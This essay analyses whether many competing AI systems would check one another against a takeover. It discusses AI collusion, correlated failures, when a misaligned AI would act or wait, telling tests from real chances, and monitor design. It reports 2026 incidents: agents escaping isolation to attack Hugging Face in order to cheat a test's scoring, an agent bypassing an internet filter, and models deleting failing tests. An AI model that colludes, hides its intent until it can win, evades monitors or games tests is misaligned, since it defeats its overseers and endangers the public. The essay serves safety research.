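Suppose each of the twenty has a 10% chance of failing during an attack. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least half of them fail is less than one in 100,000. If the twenty are products built on four models, five to each, and products on the same model fail together, the chance is about 5%. If they all run on one model, it is 10%. The number of independently built models therefore matters much more than the number of products. Dung and Mai make a similar point about alignment methods, where the value of several layers of protection depends on how correlated their failures are.

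In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano describes how such a fault could spread. Training favours whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has a good reason to perform well, because developers give more responsibility to systems that seem helpful, including those that only pretend to be. Monitoring doesn't solve the problem, because people will need AI to monitor AIs that can outthink them, and training could produce influence-seekers among the monitors too.

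These systems behave well as long as people could recover from their misbehaviour. Christiano expects them to stop during a period of vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems misbehave, the disruption puts others into situations unlike their training, and those fail as well. He calls this a correlated automation failure. The systems don't need to coordinate, because their incentives all change at about the same time.

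A takeover attempt by the leader could be the shock that sets this off. Defenders that had been reliable for years might then fail just when people needed them. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers, but he finds it very plausible that this would happen by default. One reason for hope is that developers gradually modify systems that already work, so they might get systems that do roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending to.

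### Waiting until there are enough

The reader who told Barnett that an AI too weak to win would wait also said that it might meanwhile join its predecessors and subtly influence the design of later systems so that they shared its faults. If the usual way of building AI produces misaligned systems, they will eventually be in the majority, and people could not then easily use them to shut down the next one that misbehaved.

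A second reader pointed out that this could happen even if everyone knew the systems were misaligned. People might learn to build superhuman AIs before they learned to align them. As long as no misaligned AI could win alone, each would mostly follow instructions and earn its owner a lot of money. Each company would keep the profit from its own systems while adding only a little to the shared danger. At some unpredictable point, the misaligned systems would together become strong enough to take control.

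Suppose AI does 10% of the world's work and misaligned systems do 70% of that, or 7% of all work. If AI later does 80% of the world's work and the misaligned share of AI work stays the same, misaligned systems will do 56% of all work, without any system having become more misaligned or pulled ahead of the others.

Another participant doubted that people could reliably identify misaligned AIs and still be unable to build aligned ones. With a reliable test that was easy to run, developers could check a model throughout training and revert to an earlier version whenever it failed. The participant thought it more plausible that people would strongly suspect their AIs of being misaligned but have no good way to check. A further reply questioned whether any test applied after training would work on a superintelligence that was trying to pass it. Accumulation is therefore most dangerous when companies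 can't tell which systems to withdraw.

### A bargain that leaves people out

Yudkowsky thinks that capable AIs could cooperate against people even if they had different goals. In a 2022 discussion with Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his work on nanotechnology, he imagined twenty AIs, all much more intelligent than people, that could do better by cooperating than by betraying one another. He thought it would be hubris for people to expect to trick them into betrayal. Each AI could predict how the others were likely to think, and cooperate with those that seemed likely to cooperate in return. People couldn't join the agreement, because they wouldn't understand the AIs well enough to predict them.

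Another participant gave the example of two AIs that want to remake the universe in different ways and face being switched off. Say that each values winning at 1 and being switched off at 0. If they defeat humanity together and then toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5, which is better than nothing. They would gain nothing from this deal if each regarded the other's victory as exactly as bad as its own would be good, since

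0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

Yudkowsky agreed that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other. But he thought building such a pair would take far more control over an AI's goals than current training methods give.

A critic replied that AIs with unrelated goals had no more reason to ally with one another than with people. One AI could join humanity against another, and an alliance of convenience between AIs would last only until one could overpower the other. Any AIs that were even partly aligned would be natural allies for people. This is a good reply while people still control things that AIs want, such as chips and electricity, but it weakens as people have less to offer.

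A 2022 post on the blog Bayesian Investor takes a middle position. It suggests that AIs might communicate in something richer than words, read one another's code and agree on a common goal, but they might be unsure whether a rival was running the code it had shown them. The post also argues that AIs of roughly human ability are unlikely to cooperate this closely, because evolution selected people heavily for understanding other minds, and developers probably won't select AIs for it to the same degree.

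The post compares people to cats, which get food and medical care from humans but have no say when humans organise to sterilise them. People might similarly get a good deal from each AI they dealt with but have no influence over what the AIs agreed among themselves.

### Drexler's reply

AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates Drexler's argument that developers can make collusion very difficult. Collusion is harder among many systems than among a few, and harder when the systems have different training and conflicting tasks. It is also harder when they know little about one another, cannot communicate freely and do not deal with one another repeatedly, and when one defector can ruin the plan.

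Developers have ordinary reasons to create conditions that make it harder for AIs to collude. For example, one AI might write control software for a power station, and five others with different training might then search it for flaws. To get a backdoor past them, the first AI would need each of the five to miss it or keep quiet. It might not know which systems would check its work, and it would have no way to contact them.

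A plot becomes more fragile as it grows. Suppose a plot among twenty AIs fails if any one of them reports it. If a member is 95% sure that each of the other nineteen will stay silent, and treats their decisions as independent, it is only 38% sure that all of them will. If it is 99% sure of each, it is 83% sure that all of them will. These figures don't apply to copies, because an AI that has decided to stay silent can expect its copies to decide the same. Drexler accepts that developers must often treat several copies as a single source of information.

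One reader objected that developers can't easily limit communication between models on the internet, and that language models share a lot of knowledge because they are trained on much of the same text. Drexler replied that he claimed only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so arrangements that don't prevent it aren't counterexamples. He is right about the logic, and his argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks collusion is inevitable.

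The fifth premise also requires that the systems banks, hospitals and armies actually use be among the arrangements that work. Drexler was mainly discussing AIs that answer questions, whose developers control what information reaches them. Many defender systems would instead be agents that work online for long periods and deal with other agents every day. Bayesian Investor doesn't consider Drexler's precautions prohibitively expensive but doubts that a typical software developer would take them unless concern about collusion were widespread. Bayesian Investor gives Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution.

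Yudkowsky conceded that developers might keep fairly weak AIs from cooperating, but asked how those AIs could stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler proposed using the weaker AIs to design physical defences, help build them and test them against simulated attacks. Whatever a stronger AI then planned would have limited effect. Drexler's answer therefore depends on the third premise, that people harden the world in time.

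Yudkowsky also thought that setting AIs to catch one another's lies was more dangerous than building one AI to solve a single engineering problem. Catching lies requires an understanding of deception and other minds. The engineering AI would never need to think about either, and an alarm could alert its developers if it started to.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

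The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could cheat, and were not trying to take over anything. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. Of 533 agents already using the message board, over 90% quickly joined in. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others.

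This cooperation didn't require the kind of bargain Yudkowsky described. Redwood Research suggests that it came from training in which agents work with subagents (other agents that handle part of a task). Such training rewards agents for seeking help and sharing discoveries. Redwood considers the result somewhat safer than cooperation between schemers, AIs that secretly pursue their own goals. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But this helpfulness could also undermine the fifth premise. If defender systems have the same habit, a hostile leader might get their help just by asking.

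Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that AI systems coordinate both better and much faster than people, a lesson he draws from the attack in *Import AI 471* (2026). The agents did organise quickly, with over fifty participants within a few hours. They later appointed coordinators, divided up the work and signed messages to prevent impersonation. It is less clear that they coordinated better than people. MINT's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that they also came into conflict and duplicated one another's work. One agent gave the others only about forty seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when none answered.

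About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest, a few dozen, were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of the same model count as one system, so the incident was close to an attack by a single system. It is strong evidence that copies will readily work together even when their developer tries to separate them. GPT-5.6 Sol's participation also shows that two models from the same company can cooperate.

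The incident doesn't show whether Anthropic's or Google's models would help OpenAI's models carry out an attack. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards, which suggests that the behavior isn't limited to OpenAI's agents. But agents from different companies might still refuse to help one another. A direct test would put models from several developers on the same network, let one model propose a forbidden attack, and count how many of the others joined it, ignored it or reported it to people.

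Relying on a similar system caused problems in the investigation itself. Wijk and colleagues had too many records to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was examining, and in one case did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. They found no sign that the model had lied but couldn't rule that out. A model from another developer might have made different mistakes, so comparing its analysis with Sol's would have been a useful check.

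Nobody stopped the attack quickly. Earlier agents had caused an outage on 4 July while communicating in a similar way, so OpenAI investigated and erased their messages. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the new agents were communicating by the next day. According to MINT, monitors that read the agents' reasoning would have alerted OpenAI's security staff more than a day before the break-in, but they weren't running during the tests.

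The attack grew rapidly on 11 July. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something external ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the attack undetected, which describes OpenAI's side better than Hugging Face's.

So the effective resistance came mainly from Hugging Face, which was under attack, with help from GLM-5.2, a weaker model from another developer. This gives the fifth premise some support, but the agents were trying to cheat on a test and had no plan to disable the defenders first. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents won't swarm and escape from test environments. If a company can't keep copies of one model apart, it can't safely rely on them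 as independent guards.

### Losing control without a unilateral takeover

Even if no single AI could defeat all the others, a coalition might. The crowded-world argument doesn't rule this out, because it is only about one system acting against all the others. If nine of twenty defenders joined the leader, the fact that the leader was only slightly stronger than each defender would no longer protect anyone.

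A coalition might also turn into a single system. A commenter on *What failure looks like* suggested that AIs could avoid the usual difficulties of coordinating by adopting the same goals and becoming copies of one another. A country that let the AIs running its companies merge might outcompete countries that forbade it. One AI could eventually run that country's whole economy and then turn against people, which would be a unilateral takeover in a world that had been crowded for years.

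People could also lose control without any attack. In the first half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano argues that AI will be much better at achieving goals that are easy to measure than goals that aren't. A police force, for example, can measure reported crime more easily than the crime it has prevented. A powerful AI that tries to lower reported crime may eventually do so by hiding information and discouraging complaints. Companies might similarly raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators.

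At first, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the economy became more complex, they would increasingly need AI to do that work, and that AI would also pursue measurable goals. People might be getting richer, so informed observers could reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. There might never be a point when everyone agreed that people had lost control.

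The fifth premise could hold throughout this process. Every defender system could keep doing what its user asked, as far as the user could measure, and none would have an attacker to resist. Christiano expects any state that slows down to fall behind quickly, economically and militarily, so rivalry between the systems' owners might even make the problem harder to correct.

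## Whether early failures teach enough before the first dangerous attempt

The sixth premise of the crowded-world argument is that weaker AIs will already have tried to take over and failed, and that defenders will have learned from those failures. Barnett expected developers to correct later systems after each failure. He thought a continuous takeoff that went badly would probably look more like a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista's, than a sudden conquest. His critic objected that an AI too weak to win might wait. Whether it waits depends on what it expects to happen to it in the meantime.

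### Acting now or waiting

Let *p*₁ be an AI's chance of success if it acts now and *p*₂ its chance if it acts in a year. Let *h* be the chance that it can still act by then, because its developer has not replaced it or caught it plotting, and no rival AI has taken over first. If the AI cares only about taking over, it does better by acting now when

*p*₁ > *h* × *p*₂.

Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over now and would have a 40% chance in a year. If it has a 10% chance each month of being replaced, it has a 28% chance of lasting the year. Waiting then gives it an 11% chance of taking over, so it waits. If the monthly chance of replacement is 20%, it has only a 7% chance of lasting the year. Waiting then gives it less than a 3% chance of taking over, so it acts now.

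Crowding can change all three numbers, and not always in the same direction. These figures are invented to show how.

| The AI's situation | Chance now | Chance in a year | Chance it can still act | Chance if it waits | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant developer that rarely replaces its AI | 20% | 60% | 80% | 48% | Wait |
| Many rivals, and defences improve as fast as AI does | 5% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | Act now |
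| Many rivals, but people give AI much more control each month | 5% | 60% | 10% | 6% | Wait |
| Many rivals, but later models share the AI's goals and can act for it | 5% | 40% | 70% | 28% | Wait |

Crowding makes early, weak takeover attempts more likely when it reduces an AI's future chances of success more than its present ones. This happens when newer systems will soon replace the AI or when a rival might take over first. Crowding favours waiting when the other systems are potential allies, or when an AI can expect its successors to share its goals.

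Crowding also lowers an AI's chance of taking over now, perhaps to almost nothing. The failed attempts that Barnett hoped for would therefore come mostly from AIs that had poor prospects whatever they did, or from AIs that misjudged their chances. A developer could reduce the number of attempts by promising to preserve old models instead of deleting them, but it would then have fewer failures to learn from.

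That seems a good trade, because an early attempt might succeed as well as teach defenders something. If ten successive models each make an attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. If defenders learn enough from each failure to halve the next model's chance, the chance of at least one success falls to about 10%. The lessons are valuable, but even if defenders learned this well, they would be taking a large risk to get them.

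The models that fail early are also unrepresentative of misaligned models as a whole. Suppose ten models are misaligned, and six act early while four wait. The developers catch the six, correct the fault that made them act, and see no further attempts. Their systems now look safe, although four dangerous models are still running. A participant in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* predicts a worse result, that training AIs not to scheme will just make them scheme more stealthily. Developers who train away every attempt with a 1% chance of success may get an AI that never takes a 1% chance, without learning what it would do with a 90% chance.

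### One dragon or a hundred

Yudkowsky's objection in the 2025 exchange over *The Problem* would apply even if early failures were plentiful. He asked Shlegeris to imagine a city raising a dragon that will eventually be strong enough to burn it down. The citizens can learn a lot from the dragon while it is small. But whether it matures in a day or a decade, at some point they have to rely on those lessons with a dragon that will kill them if the lessons were wrong.

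He also doesn't think it helps to have a hundred dragons growing at slightly different rates, each with an owner who believes it will serve them. People would still have learned to control groups of dragons too weak to destroy the city, and would still have to apply those methods to a group that could.

This is a fair objection to relying on experience alone. It doesn't address the other way a crowd might help, with ninety-nine nearly grown dragons stopping the hundredth. But nobody would have seen them stop a fully grown dragon before, so the resistance that the fifth premise assumes would also not have had a real test.

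Shlegeris agreed that no plan could remove all the risk, but he thought Yudkowsky had not shown that the lessons would probably fail. People routinely use things in conditions different from the ones they tested them in. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. The difference between the two situations matters only if it affects the machine. MacAskill, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, relies on a similar distinction from Christiano. Christiano agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try but denies that people can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures.

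Shlegeris then separated two changes that the dragon story combines. As AIs improve, they might start wanting to take over, and they might become able to. He saw no strong reason to expect both changes at nearly the same level of ability. Individual people, for example, are clever enough to plot against others but cannot overpower humanity.

If AIs start plotting long before they could win, researchers can study the plotting and test ways to prevent it. In the dragon story, the owners would notice hostility in young dragons and change how they bred them. If AIs start plotting only long after they surpass people, researchers will first have the help of very capable AIs that are not plotting. Another participant objected that lessons from early plotters could fail for the AIs people eventually have to trust if those AIs are far more capable.

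Greenblatt estimated how much help the second case might bring. He imagined a company with well-aligned AIs, somewhat better than top human experts, that spent 20% of its resources on making the next models safe. In two months the AIs might do as much of this work as 10,000 leading experts could in eight years, and in six months as much as those experts could in 25. He conceded that this might not be enough if takeoff were very fast or if the work needed scarce computing power. His opponent replied that Greenblatt had assumed the hardest part by starting with AIs that are already trustworthy. Greenblatt thought that part might be manageable too, but he was far from sure.

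The best reply to the dragon story is that an AI's wanting to take over and its being able to are separate changes, and continuous takeoff makes this reply more useful. But even if the two were far apart in ability, the gap might last only a few weeks if progress were fast enough. Shlegeris acknowledged that they would be more likely to arrive close together in time if progress were very rapid.

### Twenty-four changes

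Yudkowsky replied with an example that granted his opponents gradual progress and careful researchers. In it, 24 things change between the period when people can survive an AI's failures and the period when they cannot.

- Researchers see early signs of 12 of them.
- They imagine another 6 in advance and deliberately create small versions to study.
- They miss the remaining 6.

He then supposed that two-thirds of the solutions they had tested would still work despite the six changes they missed, and one-third would fail, which in his example kills everyone. He doubted that even two-thirds would work in reality, and thought the society in the example was far more careful than the real one.

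If researchers had one solution for each of the 18 changes they anticipated, about six would fail. If all 18 solutions were necessary and failed independently, the chance that they all worked would be less than 0.1%. A participant objected that good safety measures should overlap, so that one working measure is enough. Three independent monitors, each with a two-thirds chance of working, would give a 96% chance that at least one caught the AI. But a change that everyone had missed could easily make all three fail together.

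*generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, an imagined dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about AI, questions the use of a long list of changes. Someone can make almost any success look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. If success requires 24 steps to go right and each has a 95% chance, multiplying them gives an overall chance of 29%. An overall chance of 90% would require about 99.6% for each step, which sounds overconfident. The optimist thinks the error is to treat connected problems as independent. A critic could once have listed hands, birds, composition and colour as separate problems for image generators, but improvements in the same underlying model solved many of them together.

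A commenter on the dialogue replies that multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each probability takes account of the earlier successes and no optional step is treated as required. So the dialogue shows that Yudkowsky's number of changes cannot establish a high risk by itself, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. To judge the risk, one would have to know what the changes were and how they were connected.

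Another participant in the 2025 exchange asked him for examples. Under gradual progress, this participant expected most of the relevant changes to arrive one at a time. For example, an AI might first learn to behave well only when it knew people were testing it, and later become able to invent dangerous new technology. Suppose six missed changes each independently have a 20% chance of breaking the defences. If all six arrive at the same time as the ability to take over, the defences have a 74% chance of failing then. If five arrive earlier and people repair the damage after each, only the sixth is still untested, and that chance falls to 20%.

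The same participant suggested one exception, in which each AI might judge whether joining a takeover was better than its alternatives, and many could change their answer at once as others joined. That would resemble Christiano's correlated failures. In what appears to be a reply, Yudkowsky accepted the participant's examples and added others, including AIs becoming smarter than any person, then smarter than humanity, and writing their own successors.

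He also appears to have written a comment saying that existing methods were already failing. Anthropic's Sonnet models, for example, sometimes deleted tests that their code could not pass instead of fixing the code. The commenter asked why there was no worldwide halt while researchers found a remedy. Shlegeris replied that he had not predicted one, and that companies would probably be much more reckless than he would like. He had claimed that gradual progress would give careful people a chance to experiment. He thought that if those people had found ways to stop this sort of cheating and kept them working as models improved, the methods would probably still work after one more tenfold increase in effective compute.

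Shlegeris said he would start to expect surprises at every such increase if strange behaviours kept appearing that researchers could not have found in weaker models. He did not think this had happened much. Yudkowsky's side answered that a problem people overlook can kill them just as surely as one they could not have found. Shlegeris is right that gradual progress makes it possible to find problems in weaker models, but a safety argument also needs a prediction of whether people will look for them.

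A team's record with early failures gives some evidence of how it will handle the first dangerous attempt. A commenter on *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* argues that a team that keeps noticing and fixing problems has shown it can repair them, but has given less reason to expect it to prevent the next one. A team that predicts and prevents minor problems deserves somewhat more trust when the stakes rise. Barnett's process of patching after each failure produces a record of repair, but the last problem before a takeover requires a team that can prevent it.

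Failures may also show that something is wrong without showing how to fix it. In the discussion of Barnett's post, a commenter who broadly agreed with Soares imagined a cautious project with a lead of several years whose systems keep failing their safety tests. The project might lose its lead while looking for a deeper solution, ignore some of the tests, or keep adding small repairs until a system finds a gap in them. In a crowded field, a rival is close behind, so the project is more likely to lose its lead and more tempted to ignore tests or rely on small repairs.

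### When the opportunity is real

Another participant, trying to restate Yudkowsky's point, thought AI differed from almost every other technology because it might know whether it had a real chance to take over. Engineers can learn from crash-testing a car because the cars they sell are nearly identical to the ones they crash. The participant compared an AI to a satellite with a "test mode" and a "launch mode" that run substantially different code, and said engineers may use only test mode until the satellite is in space.

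One answer is to build false opportunities convincing enough to fool the AI. The participant doubted that people could do this for a superintelligence. Shlegeris replied that they could do it with weaker AIs and use the results to improve their methods.

False opportunities can deter an AI even if it can often tell them from real ones. Suppose 1 apparent opportunity in 100 is real, and an AI that acts on a real one succeeds half the time. If the AI cannot tell them apart, acting on any one of them has a 0.5% chance of success. If it judges 90% of cases correctly, an opportunity that looks real to it has about an 8% chance of being real, so its chance of success is still only about 4%. But if it judges 99.9% correctly, that opportunity has a 91% chance of being real, and its chance of success is about 45%. This protection is strongest against the weaker AIs that defenders want to learn from,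 and could disappear as AIs get better at recognising tests.

A real opportunity would also be hard to imitate because it would be large and complicated. To fake control of a power grid, developers would have to fake the operators' messages, the news and the responses of other companies' AIs. A crowded world gives the AI more details to check and more reason to doubt that an easy victory is genuine.

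### What companies and governments did with the warnings of 2026

In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky warned that a disaster might have no smaller one before it, or one that drew little response, and gave the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. The events of 2026 partly test whether smaller disasters would draw little response. None of the incidents that companies disclosed appears to have been a takeover attempt, so they are poor evidence about whether a calculating AI would reveal itself.

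At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured hacking tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 put in a public code library ran on 15 systems. The earliest incident was in April, so other developers had to wait about three months to learn from it. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

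The companies responded by pausing some of their work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the part of its training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August.

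On 20 September, a little over three weeks after that run began, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around the filter meant to limit its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other uses that gave them tools. The Associated Press connected this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On either account, OpenAI was still struggling to keep its agents inside their limits two months after the July attack.

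Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This was costly for a company selling AI in a close race, so it is some evidence that warnings can change what companies do.

Other companies acted more cautiously without having had a comparable public incident. Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, though he implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

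Most of these measures gained time. A training pause strengthens a company's defenses only if the company uses it to improve its monitoring or close the routes by which agents escape. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards, which would strengthen its defenses if they worked. The September escape is a reason to doubt that the August pause did enough. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept customers from using it but could not protect OpenAI from the copies it was testing internally.

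The clearest example of hardening in 2026 was Project Glasswing, whose partners found and repaired software flaws before attackers could use them. Anthropic started it because of what Mythos Preview could do in tests, without waiting for an AI to attack anyone. This helps the crowded-world argument in one respect, because people who measure a weaker system's abilities can prepare for a stronger one even if no AI ever makes a failed attempt. But since no failed attempt prompted Glasswing, it is not evidence for the sixth premise.

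Governments responded mainly with promises and new channels for discussion. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps* (2026) describes it as voluntary. No court can enforce it, so it strengthens a company's defences only if that company lets the auditor find faults and corrects them. Four days earlier, the United States and China had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could help one country's developers learn sooner from the other's failures.

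The slowdown was temporary. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in November, and it had presumably ended its pause on evaluations by December, when AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Unlike the summer's pauses, Anthropic's six-week delay at the end of November was time the company set aside for safeguards before release. Outsiders could check whether such delays achieve anything by recreating the conditions of the July and September incidents, with simulated targets in place of the outside ones, and counting how many of the newest agents still try to get out.
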